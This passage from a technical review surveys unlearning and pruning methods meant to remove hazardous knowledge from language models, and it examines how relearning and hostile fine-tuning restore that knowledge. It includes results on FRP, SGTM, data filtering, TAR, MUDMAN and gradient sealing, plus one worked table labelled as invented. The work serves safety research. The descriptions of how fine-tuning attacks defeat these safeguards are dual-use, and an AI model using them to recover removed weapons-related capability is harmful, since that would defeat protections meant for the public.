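Researchers also need to search over training settings, since a single failed attempt is weak evidence that recovery is impossible. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, which control the size of each training step, and checked accuracy after each of six passes through the data. They also tested RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, and with a wider search they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. Picking the best of many runs inflates scores slightly, so researchers should run the same search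 on the control models.

Even a wide search covers only one kind of recovery. Ha, Park and Yoon (2026) found in *Unlearning's Blind Spots* that ordinary retraining on a few examples mostly failed to restore a forgotten class in image classifiers. A different technique restored it from a handful of examples, because the models still grouped images of that class together internally.

Finally, a model may fail to relearn anything because its general abilities are broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that models treated with RMU regained about 27 percentage points on WMDP questions after modest retraining, while models whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little. Without a test of general ability, the collapsed models would look the most secure.

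### Why current evaluations are inconclusive

Feng and colleagues mainly object that evaluations can both overstate and understate what a model has forgotten. They found that, besides accidental teaching, the format of the training data affects the results. Models generally needed fewer examples to relearn when the retraining text had the same format as the unlearning text, so a tester who doesn't know which format the developer used may underestimate how easily the material returns.

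Measured recovery also depends on how answers are scored. A test can count either the letter, from A to D, to which the model gives the highest probability, or the answer whose full text has the highest average probability. After retraining, unlearned models tended to return to their original accuracy when scored by letter but not when scored by full text, particularly after NPO. The multiple-choice format may therefore exaggerate how much usable knowledge has returned.

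Feng and colleagues extend the argument to attacks that leave the weights alone and add an optimised string of text to the prompt. They estimate that a 100-token string can carry about 1,500 bits of information, while the correct answers it produced on WMDP's biology questions amount to about 1,430 bits, so in principle the string itself could have supplied the answers. This comparison is less persuasive than the TOFU experiment because attackers optimise such strings on fewer than ten questions, from which they can learn almost nothing about the answers to the other thousand or more. A simpler explanation is that the string helps the model with the answer format. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, accuracy was 53.9% when they scored answer letters but only 26.3% when they scored written answers.

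They recommend that evaluators state how much information a test could have added to the model and report results in several formats. They also suggest checking whether a short prompt can still make the model reproduce a removed passage word for word, which would show that unlearning has failed. Even if no short prompt does this, the model may still know the content.

### Measuring the speed of relearning

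Relearning time is the number of training steps, or sometimes seconds, that an edited model needs to regain a chosen level of accuracy. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, propose a measure that uses the whole course of retraining. Their relearning convergence delay over K steps is

D = Σ (E_t − E*), summed from t = 0 to K

where E_t is the model's error on the forget set after t steps and E* is the error once it has fully learned that set. A larger D means slower relearning.

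Suppose two models both start with an error 0.6 above E* and both reach E* at step 4. The first has an excess error of 0.1 at steps 1, 2 and 3, so its delay is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. The second stays at 0.6 until step 4, so its delay is 2.4. Their relearning times are the same, but an attacker would have a nearly working version of the first after one step.

Tran and Woo also connect the delay to the Hessian. For gradient descent with a suitable step size on a convex loss, which has a single valley, they prove that

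D ≤ (λ_max / λ_min) × (starting loss − final loss)

where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest curvatures of the loss in any direction. Relearning can be slow when the loss is very steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. But this is only an upper limit, so a high value does not guarantee slow relearning, and the losses of language models are not convex.

The delay also has practical weaknesses. It depends on the step size and the optimiser, and a model can get a high value by starting out badly damaged. Tran and Woo tested it only on image classifiers and an image generator. They designed their own unlearning method to raise the delay, but on the generator, where they used a different optimiser, the method lowered it from 538 to 517 when added to one existing technique and from 530 to 507 when added to another. Because the model retrains on the forget set itself, its delay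 must also be compared with that of a model never taught that set, as with relearning time.

### A worked example with invented results

Suppose a developer prunes three copies of a model in different ways and runs a held-out recovery test with 300 four-option questions. The numbers below are invented.

| Model | Held-out accuracy before retraining | After harmless text | After the other removed facts | MMLU after the other removed facts |
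|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 64% | 63% | 66% | 60% |
| Never taught the subject | 27% | 27% | 35% | 59% |
| Pruned copy A | 30% | 33% | 58% | 58% |
| Pruned copy B | 29% | 29% | 36% | 57% |
| Pruned copy C | 26% | 26% | 27% | 27% |

Retraining on the other facts raises the never-taught model's score from 27% to 35%, so only scores clearly above 35% are evidence of retained knowledge.

Copy A kept most of the knowledge. Its recovery rate is 58/66, or 88%. Subtracting the never-taught model's 35% from both scores gives 23/31, or 74%, which is a better estimate of how much it kept. Harmless text raised its score by only three points, so a developer who tested only with harmless text would have missed the remaining knowledge.

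Copy B has a high recovery rate of 36/66, or 55%, but it scores only one point more than the never-taught model, so the test provides no evidence that B kept any of the knowledge. With 300 questions, the margin of error on that one-point difference is about eight points, so B could still have kept more than a quarter of the knowledge. The developer should test B with more questions, written answers and a wider search over training settings.

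Copy C has the lowest score after retraining, but its MMLU score is close to chance. It may have lost the hazardous knowledge, or it may be too damaged to use or relearn anything. The developer should repair its general abilities by training it on harmless data and then repeat the test.

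## How quickly pruned models relearn

A pruned language model can regain a deleted ability within a few passes through training data that demonstrate it. Training on harmless text restores much less of the ability, provided the text makes little use of the inputs to the deleted weights.

### Deleting half the neurons in small models

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) probably ran the first direct test of relearning in pruned language models, in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They fine-tuned three small models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, to pick out the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They then compared each neuron's average activation on place names with its average on other words, deleted the half of all neurons with the largest differences, and retrained the model on the same task.

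The models were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the names and rarely marks anything else as a name. For all kinds of name together, DistilBERT's F1 fell from 0.937 to 0.034 after pruning. It recovered to 0.915 after two epochs of retraining (two passes through the data) and to 0.928 after eight. Deleting the neurons most related to people's names gave much the same result.

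Lo and colleagues ranked the neurons again after retraining to see which layers now represented the concept. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the neurons most closely tied to place names fell from 22% to 9%, while the share two layers earlier rose from 14% to 20%. DistilGPT2 changed similarly, and in GPT-2 the concept spread more evenly across the layers.

The neurons that took over had often already responded to related words. One DistilBERT neuron originally had "Bronze" and "Egyptian" among its five strongest words. After two epochs of retraining, its top five included "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus", and after eight, they included "Bronze" again, along with "Maltese" and "Malaysian". The neuron had picked up place names without losing its earlier role. Lo and colleagues caution that this link between old and new roles is only a tendency.

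So surviving neurons can take over a deleted concept, much as the surviving parameters did in the 1989 digit reader. But the experiment can't show that any knowledge of place names survived the pruning. The model was retrained on the full set of labelled sentences from the original task, with thousands of place names marked, so it could have learned the task from scratch. The original fine-tuning took only three epochs on the same data, so recovery in two epochs isn't obviously faster than learning from the start.

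Lo and colleagues' test also lacked a control model that had never had the ability. *Lost but not erased* (2026) included such controls when testing speech models that had learned German and then switched to another language. The models that had once learned German reached 70% accuracy in it in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had learned only the second language, and most of the advantage came from their earliest layers. Lo and colleagues measured performance only every two epochs, which is too coarse to reveal a difference of that size.

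Lo and colleagues compared targeted pruning with random pruning in DistilGPT2. Deleting a random half of the neurons lowered F1 from 0.443 to 0.219, whereas deleting the half most related to place names lowered it only from 0.434 to 0.385. After two epochs of retraining, F1 was 0.330 for the randomly pruned model and 0.454 for the targeted one. Lo and colleagues attribute the targeted model's faster recovery to the special role of concept neurons. A simpler explanation is that random pruning did more damage, so that model had more to recover.

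### Forget-Retain Pruning

Chen and colleagues designed a pruning method specifically to resist relearning. Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP) uses the same input strengths as Wanda, measured once on forget text and once on retain text. For the weight W_ij, which connects input j to output i, it computes

f_ij = |W_ij| · x_j(forget) / x_j(retain)

r_ij = |W_ij| · x_j(retain) / x_j(forget)

where x_j is the strength of input j on each body of text. (Each denominator also contains a tiny constant.) FRP then ranks all the weights that feed the same output, giving the largest value the highest rank, and combines the ranks:

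S_ij = rank(f_ij) − β · rank(r_ij) + λ · rank(|W_ij|)

The first term favours pruning weights that matter more on forget text, and the second protects weights that matter more on retain text. The third favours pruning large weights, because deleting a tiny one has little effect. In the main settings, FRP zeroes the top 3% of the weights feeding each output, in feed-forward layers only.

Chen and colleagues may not have run exactly this rule. Ranking does not change the order of the f_ij values within a group, so with a small β the formula should favour large weights at least as strongly as f_ij alone does. Yet f_ij alone made the model useless, as described earlier, and FRP did not. One passage in the paper describes ranking the input ratio and the weight's size separately, which would explain the difference. The role of β is also unclear, because a larger value preserves more usefulness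 in the main results, but the paper recommends keeping it small for the same purpose. Anyone repeating the work should check the published code.

The main tests used TOFU's invented authors. Chen and colleagues unlearned a tenth of the authors in a Llama model with one billion weights, then retrained it for one epoch on harmless text about the other authors, on the removed facts, or on both. They compared FRP with RMU and with the selective pruning of Pochinkov and Schoots. All columns except the first give extraction strength, where lower means less recall:

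| Model | Usefulness before retraining | Before retraining | After harmless text | After removed facts | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never taught the facts | 0.593 | 0.060 | 0.059 | 0.071 | 0.070 |
| RMU | 0.577 | 0.056 | 0.291 | 0.420 | 0.701 |
| Selective pruning | 0.499 | 0.131 | 0.200 | 0.213 | 0.275 |
| FRP | 0.408 | 0.062 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.121 |

FRP resisted one epoch of retraining far better than RMU, though it also did much more damage. With longer training on both kinds of text, the facts came back. The next table gives extraction strength for the same task, using a different RMU model:

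| Epochs of retraining | Never taught the facts | FRP | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.120 | 0.137 | 0.461 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.203 | 0.255 | 0.792 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.318 | 0.404 | 0.936 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.752 | 0.820 | 0.999 |

The never-taught model needed ten epochs to reach 0.365, while the FRP model probably passed that level between the fifth and sixth. Something in its remaining weights apparently helped it relearn the facts, so FRP had not removed them completely. FRP's lead over NPO after ten epochs was small.

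The results of relearning tests depend heavily on the training settings. No model regained much at the lowest learning rate, and retraining damaged all of them at the highest. At the rates in between, one epoch raised FRP's extraction strength to at most 0.207, compared with 0.135 for the never-taught model and 0.611 for RMU. Plain gradient descent recovered nothing from any model at the learning rate tested. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports a similar pattern with WMDP's biology questions. Some well-known unlearning methods slowed relearning at low learning rates, but none prevented it once the researchers tried a wide enough range of rates.

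Extraction strength also counts only exact reproduction, so a model that has relearned a fact in different words may still score low. This may be why retraining FRP's model on reworded versions of the removed facts raised the score only to 0.075.

### Why harmless text restores so little

A weight's gradient, as noted earlier, contains its input as a factor:

∂L/∂W_ij = (∂L/∂y_i) · x_j

where y_i is output i and x_j is input j. If x_j is zero throughout the training text, the gradient is zero too, and a deleted weight stays at zero. Chen and colleagues use this to explain FRP's durability. It deletes weights whose inputs are strong on forget text and weak on retain text, so training on retain text hardly moves them.

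The two-input neuron used earlier to illustrate deletion shows roughly how large the effect is. After pruning, its weights are 0.8 and 0. On the everyday example, with inputs 1 and 0.1, it outputs 0.80 instead of 0.85, and the gradient for the deleted weight is −0.01. On the unwanted example, that gradient is −4, 400 times as large. Plain gradient descent on the everyday example alone would restore the output to 0.85 while raising the deleted weight only to about 0.005, a hundredth of its old value.

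Plain gradient descent is rare in practice, however. AdamW, the optimiser in most of Chen and colleagues' retraining runs, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a weight with small but consistent gradients can move as fast as one with large gradients. If both of the neuron's weights moved at the same pace, the deleted one would reach about 0.045 instead of 0.005. Only an input that stays at zero fully protects a deleted weight from relearning, and most inputs in a language model are at least slightly active on any text.

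The argument also relies on the inputs staying fixed. In a deep network they come from earlier layers, which training also changes, so a small input can become large. The remaining weights elsewhere in the network can also compensate for the deleted ones.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies the syntax of harmless text as a hidden cause of recovery. Text that shares sentence patterns with the removed material may activate some of the same inputs, even if its subject is unrelated.

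Training on hazardous text removes most of the protection, because it activates the inputs that FRP searches for. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Orgad and colleagues used this harder test on B-TAP, and 30 harmful examples were enough to restore most harmful replies.

Even RMU can look durable if the model is then trained only on harmless text. In a Llama model with three billion weights, that training raised extraction strength only from 0.034 to 0.058. Training on the removed facts alone raised it to 0.075, but training on both raised it to 0.810.

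### Hazardous knowledge in Qwen2.5-14B

Chen and colleagues also applied FRP to WMDP's cybersecurity questions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but retrained the models only on harmless text:

| Model | Cybersecurity before retraining | Cybersecurity after | MMLU before retraining | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.3% | 58.1% | 78.8% | 79.2% |
| RMU | 47.9% | 55.2% | 78.2% | 79.1% |
| Selective pruning | 51.5% | 51.3% | 76.4% | 77.1% |
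| FRP | 42.9% | 41.7% | 66.8% | 70.7% |

RMU's model regained about 70% of the accuracy it had lost, while FRP's regained none. But FRP lowered the MMLU score by 12 points, a very large loss for a model that people are meant to use. It also left cybersecurity accuracy well above chance, and even after retraining, the model kept half of the original margin above chance.

A model's score may also fail to rise after retraining because it had little to regain. As a control, Chen and colleagues added random noise to the feed-forward weights of the same model. The noise removed almost no knowledge, yet the model's cybersecurity score fell from 56.2% before retraining to 53.5% after, a larger fall than FRP's. Xiao and colleagues point out that changes in accuracy are hard to interpret when methods start from different levels. They prefer to match models that had nearly the same accuracy before retraining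 and compare their accuracy on held-out questions afterward.

FRP was less durable in Zephyr-7B. Cybersecurity accuracy fell from 44.6% to 34.4% after pruning, then rose to 37.6% after training on harmless text, recovering almost a third of the loss. With RMU, accuracy rose from 27.0% to 42.4%, so FRP was still the more durable method. However, FRP lowered the MMLU score by about five points, compared with about one for RMU.

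These results are some evidence that pruning can make hazardous knowledge harder to recover by accident, for instance when a customer fine-tunes a model on ordinary text. They provide little evidence about whether pruning hinders an attacker who has text on cybersecurity. In that harder setting, the best method from Xiao and colleagues has resisted recovery better, with almost no loss on MMLU.

### Distance from the original weights

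FRP's results also bear on a dispute about what makes unlearning last. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, argue that a model resists relearning better when unlearning has moved its weights further from their original values. They measure the distance as

‖θ_u − θ_0‖

which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights.

One study used small image classifiers, which made it practical to train the ideal comparison model from scratch without the forget set. In one experiment, the forget set was 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. Typical pictures would not have shown whether unlearning had worked, because a classifier recognises them whether or not it has seen them. After unlearning, accuracy on the unusual pictures was around 50%, close to that of the comparison model. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone then raised it to nearly 100%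 for several unlearning methods, while the comparison model stayed at around 50%. The unlearned models had evidently retained information about the forgotten pictures.

Models whose weights had moved further during unlearning generally recovered less. One of the most durable methods added random noise to every weight and then fine-tuned the model on the retain set. Retraining that model on harmless pictures raised its accuracy on the forgotten pictures from 46% to 59%. The noise probably erases wanted and unwanted knowledge alike, and fine-tuning on the retain set then restores only the wanted part. This would be much harder with a language model, because no practical retain set covers everything the model knows.

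Distance did not fully explain resistance to relearning, even in image classifiers. The most resistant methods had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images. One method designed to maximise distance lost its resistance in a larger network, though Siddiqui and colleagues suspect this was because they reused the settings from the smaller one.

Chen and colleagues reply that it matters more which weights have moved. Their predictor, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), compares the pattern of squared weight changes, D, with the two sets of importance scores in FRP:

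FRAG = cos(f, D) − cos(r, D)

Here the cosine is 1 when two patterns are proportional and 0 when they do not overlap. FRAG is therefore high when an edit mainly changes weights that matter more on forget text. Computing it requires the original model, the edited model and a few hundred short passages, but no retraining.

Both predictors were tested on 30 unlearned TOFU models, leaving out those with collapsed general abilities. A perfect predictor of durability would have a rank correlation of −1 with the rise in extraction strength after retraining on both kinds of text. The correlation was −0.36 for distance and −0.78 for FRAG. Without the FRP models, it was −0.10 for distance and −0.74 for FRAG, so FRAG's success does not depend on including FRP, the method that shares its scores.

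How far a method moves a model's weights can be a misleading guide to how well the model resists relearning. In the three-billion-weight Llama model, selective pruning moved the weights on average more than 100 times as far as NPO did, yet extraction strength rose about twice as much after retraining as it did with NPO.

However, FRAG gives all the fine-tuning methods scores close to zero, so part of its correlation may just reflect the difference between pruned and fine-tuned models. The correlation also depends heavily on the choice of importance score. Across 15 of the smaller models, it was −0.92 with input strengths and −0.79 with a curvature score in the style of Optimal Brain Damage, but +0.57, the wrong sign, with Fisher values.

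Both sides of this dispute have precedents in small networks that psychologists used as models of memory. *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (1998) retrained such networks on part of what they had once learned, and their performance on the rest also improved. This improvement was greater when the weights moved back further towards their earlier values. In *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, how well a network relearned varied considerably with where it had been damaged.

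Distance may still be useful if researchers measure it in the model's activations on forget text. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) compares two versions of the same unlearning methods, one that adjusts each weight separately and one that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. The second version had lower extraction strength after relearning in every case. With RMU, it had also moved the activations on forget text further from their original values, and the paper suggests that a larger shift takes more training to undo. This measure ignores changes that affect only other text, so it is closer to FRAG than to the total distance between weights.

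### Whether general damage explains slow relearning

FRP's models may relearn slowly because they are too damaged to learn anything quickly. This is plausible because FRP lowered usefulness on TOFU by almost a third, and models whose general behaviour had collapsed also recovered little in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*.

To check whether loss of usefulness explained the difference between RMU and FRP, Chen and colleagues ran both methods at several strengths and compared models with about the same usefulness. At a usefulness of about 0.52, retraining on both kinds of text raised extraction strength by 0.304 for RMU and 0.156 for FRP. At about 0.45, the rises were 0.228 and 0.075. Loss of usefulness therefore cannot account for the whole difference.

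FRP's advantage over selective pruning is less certain. With 5% of the feed-forward weights deleted, selective pruning had a usefulness of 0.499 and a rise of 0.144. FRP's rise was 0.079 at a usefulness of 0.483, but 0.156 at about 0.52. FRP probably does somewhat better at equal usefulness, though by much less than the main results suggest. On MUSE-News, a benchmark for forgetting news articles, the rises after training on harmless text were nearly equal, at 0.067 for FRP and 0.072 for selective pruning, and FRP again did more damage.

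The Qwen results give some further evidence against the sceptic. FRP lowered cybersecurity accuracy by 15.4 points and MMLU by 12.0, whereas random noise lowered them by 2.1 and 4.8. Relative to the drop in MMLU, FRP's effect on cybersecurity was about three times as large as that of noise. Training on harmless text then raised the pruned model's MMLU score by almost four points without restoring its cybersecurity knowledge, so the model could evidently still recover some abilities.

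The pruned model could relearn the TOFU facts faster than an undamaged model could learn them for the first time. Leftover knowledge speeds up relearning, but general damage from pruning slows it down. If the damage did slow the pruned model, more of the facts survived than its relearning speed suggests.

Researchers could separate the two effects by teaching the pruned and original models the same new, harmless facts. If both learned them equally fast, the pruned model's slow relearning would be specific to the deleted material. If the pruned model learned them more slowly, the difference in speed would indicate how much of its apparent resistance came from damage. Chen and colleagues matched models for usefulness, depth of forgetting, number of deletions and distance, but did not run this test.

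## Making a deletion harder to undo

Pruning a finished model usually leaves enough behind for someone to restore the deleted ability by retraining. A developer who hasn't yet trained the model can instead gather the hazardous knowledge into weights chosen in advance, then delete those weights at the end of training. For existing models, some unlearning methods are designed to withstand retraining, but most have been tested only mildly.

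### Giving the capability its own weights

Saliency scores estimate where a model stores a capability. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, instead controls where the model stores it by limiting which weights each training text can change. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces an improved version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM).

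Before training, the developer reserves a few attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer for the hazardous subject. The training software then treats three groups of text differently:

- **Text labelled hazardous:** The model makes its predictions with all its weights, and the software computes every gradient as usual. It then sets the gradients of the general weights to zero, so only the reserved weights change.
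- **Text labelled harmless:** The software sets the reserved weights to zero while the model makes its predictions. The general weights learn to work without them, and the reserved weights stay as they were.
- **Unlabelled text:** Training proceeds normally and can change any weight.

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. This prunes the model without scoring the weights, because the developer already knows which ones to delete.

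The original form of gradient routing blocks gradients at the neurons' activations instead of at the weights. This method disturbs the gradients that reach other parts of the model and still lets hazardous text change each layer's outgoing weights. When Shilov and colleagues tried it on Wikipedia text, the final losses were about as high as those that a model trained on filtered data had reached after only 20% of its training.

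Developers need the unlabelled group because nobody can label every hazardous passage in a huge text collection. Some hazardous text will end up in that group, where it could train hazardous knowledge into the general weights. In practice, once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in hazardous text, similar text mostly updates them even without a label, an effect researchers call absorption.

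To measure absorption, Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove its Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This fraction was smaller for larger models, at least between 8 million and 64 million weights. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it. But Spanish has many words that never appear in English stories, so it is probably much easier to isolate than weapons-related virology.

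### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

In a more realistic test, the team trained a 254-million-weight model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer for biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which left out biology articles, and a strict one, which also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

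The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss. A high figure is good for biology and bad for everything else:

| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General subjects | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The negative figures arise because the compute saved by filtering went to training on more general text. SGTM removed slightly more biology than either filter. It kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter but less than the weak one. Shilov and colleagues still judge SGTM's trade-off better because, at any given loss on the other subjects, its loss on biology was higher. With article labels this good, though, a developer might reasonably prefer the weak filter, which is simpler and does less damage to neighbouring subjects.

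The team then fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of a model trained on everything:

| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

Recovery took seven times as many steps with SGTM as with RMU, the fine-tuning method. The match with the strict filter is more informative, because the filtered model had seen very little biology. The original training text contained about 137 million tokens of biology, and recovery took about two-thirds of that amount. That looks more like relearning the subject than uncovering hidden knowledge.

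General damage might have slowed the SGTM model's recovery, so the team also fine-tuned filtered models that it had stopped training early, when they matched the SGTM model's loss on general subjects. The SGTM model took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered model, but its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that the deletion had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

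These models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP, so the evidence consists of losses, not answers to hazardous questions. SGTM also has a drawback for developers who want to keep a full version for trusted users, because the Wikipedia model was poor at biology even before deletion. An ordinary model would have reached the same biology loss with 85% less compute. Looser masking cut that figure to 30% but also made the deletion somewhat less thorough.

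### Removable modules in larger models

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) scaled up the idea in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, using models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. Their method, GRAM, adds a small feed-forward module to every layer for each sensitive subject. Text on a subject always updates that subject's module and sometimes the shared weights too. The developer can then delete any combination of modules. One training run produced five versions of the model, using a fifth of the compute needed to train five separate models on filtered data.

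When every text was labelled, GRAM removed virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language about as well as filtering did. A simpler method did about as well. It trains the main model without the sensitive text, then trains an adapter on each subject. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the developer can leave out.

GRAM had a clear advantage when half of the training text was unlabelled. After deletion, its loss on the removed subjects matched that of an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering and for adapters. GRAM still left a lot of ability in place, however. To test recovery, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned on only about half a million tokens per subject, whereas the models had originally seen about 40 million. They describe this as a test against a limited adversary.

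Gradient routing has to happen while the model is learning the capability, so it can't move knowledge that a trained model already has. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies it to adapters on trained models with up to 32 billion weights, but the original weights stay frozen, so deleting the adapters can remove only what the model learned while they were being trained. Jin and colleagues ran into a similar limit with their copied experts.

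### Data filtering as the yardstick

The strongest evidence of durable removal comes from models that never saw the hazardous text. *Deep Ignorance* (ICLR 2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. A keyword list flagged documents about dual-use biology, which made up 8–9% of the total. The strong filter removed all of them, while a weaker version used a second classifier to put some back. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute and did not measurably reduce unrelated abilities.

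The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning, more than ten times as many as the best post-training defences. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise their WMDP scores, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations when it processes hazardous material. Suitable attack text might also be expensive. *Deep Ignorance* notes that the WMDP questions and training documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material could be harder to assemble.

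However, a filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone puts in its prompt. The filtered models did well on 1,000 questions the team wrote from the abstracts of biology papers when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence worked against fine-tuning combined with text supplied in the prompt. Pruning that removes only stored facts would presumably have the same weakness, even if the deletion were permanent.

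Filtering training data is also less useful against harmful behaviour than against hazardous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* tested models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. The paper suggests that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests.

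### Rehearsing the attack during unlearning

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method for models that have already learned the hazardous material. TAR starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard. It then repeatedly simulates several steps of hostile fine-tuning, measures how unsafe the resulting model is, and adjusts the weights from before the attack so that the same attack would achieve less.

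TAR has performed poorly in later tests. The *Deep Ignorance* team left it out of their comparison because it required a lot of compute and was delicate. They also cite two studies in which it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and other abilities. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) includes TAR among these defences. Rehearsal seems to protect a model mainly against attacks that resemble the rehearsed ones.

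Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, keep the rehearsal of relearning but limit the damage. Their method trains a copy of the model on the forget set, uses the copy to compute an unlearning gradient, and applies that gradient to the main model. They think this works because ordinary unlearning makes harmful components dormant, and back-propagation cannot identify them in that state. Relearning reactivates these components in the copy, so the next gradient can target them.

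For each weight, MUDMAN applies the unlearning gradient only if it has the same sign as the retain gradient:

g_final = g_unlearn if sign(g_unlearn) = sign(g_retain), and 0 otherwise

MUDMAN makes an update only if it should help both to remove the hazardous capability and to preserve the model's other abilities. It also rescales the unlearning gradient to a constant size, because the gradient otherwise shrinks and progress slows. It changes only the weights leading into feed-forward neurons, since these can switch a neuron off. Training then can't change that neuron's weights, just as it can't change those of a fully deleted neuron.

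Sondej and colleagues tested MUDMAN on models with 14 million to one billion weights and report that it outperformed TAR by 40%. They compared it with a version of TAR that lacked the usual first stage, not with the full method. In the WMDP biology test, they allowed the MMLU score, excluding questions on biology and health, to drop by at most one percentage point. They describe the extra compute and memory as minimal, although they ran hundreds of trials to find good settings for each method.

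The result may also look better than it is, because Sondej and colleagues used those trials to choose their settings. In each trial, they unlearned the material, retrained the model in a fixed way and measured how much came back, so the settings they chose suit that form of retraining. They did not run a held-out recovery test, but suggest one for future work.

### Distilling an unlearned model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. As the English and Korean experiment showed, a student that starts from random weights does not acquire knowledge that never appears in the teacher's outputs. Lee and colleagues therefore used ordinary fine-tuning to make a model unlearn a capability, then distilled that model into a new one with random weights. In several cases, the student relearned the capability almost as slowly as a model trained without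 the relevant text.

Training a fresh student takes a lot of compute, so they also tried a partial version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_student = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α at 0 nothing changes, and with both constants at 1 the student starts from scratch. A higher α made relearning slower and usually made the repair more expensive.

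At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the durability of retraining on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute and labels for 0.01% of the training text. The experiments used small models that had learned Korean or arithmetic. The attacks lasted 500 steps at several learning rates, and the team reported the most successful one, which makes the test stricter than one with a single learning rate.

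The results were less impressive for hazardous knowledge. On Gemma-2-2B, UNDO slowed relearning of WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material under seven kinds of attack, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average. Other robust methods had a similar trade-off between resistance to relearning and MMLU performance. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original training. A company that already distils its models to make them cheaper to run could add an unlearning step at little extra cost, and would have far more text for the repair.

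### Sealing the gradients

An attacker's fine-tuning depends on gradients, so another approach is to make the relevant ones small before release. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, do this through the gates in a model's feed-forward layers. Each gate takes a number u and scales a neuron's output by φ(u). The gradient for the gate's weights is

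c · φ′(u) · h

where h is the layer's input, φ′ is the slope of φ, and c contains the other factors. In Llama and Qwen models, φ′(u) is close to zero when u is strongly negative.

The method first fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on hazardous text and finds the gates whose u rises most. It then trains the original model with a penalty of max(0, u − τ)² on those gates, where τ is a negative threshold. The penalty pushes u down on hazardous text until little gradient passes through the gates. The training also suppresses hazardous answers and preserves ordinary ones.

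The main WMDP test used Zephyr-7B, with separate documents for the defence and the attack. The table gives accuracy after 125 of the attack's 150 training steps:

| Defence | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 43.8% |
| NPO | 36.4% | 31.1% |
| RMU | 34.8% | 32.5% |
| Gradient sealing | 34.1% | 30.2% |

Gradient sealing's lead is about one percentage point or less. A larger problem is that the attack barely affected RMU, even though other researchers have used modest retraining to recover most of the knowledge RMU suppresses. The attack was therefore too weak to show that sealing is durable. Tests this weak are common. In *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, for example, Tian and Zhou fine-tuned their models on at most 50 examples.

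Sealing also failed in one of the harder cases. Li and colleagues tried to stop models from learning facts about TOFU's invented authors, using different facts about the same authors to choose the gates. On Qwen3.5-9B, extraction strength after five epochs was 0.93 with sealing and 0.91 with no defence. Sealing reduced it to 0.45 only when the defender trained on the attacker's data, which a real developer would not have.

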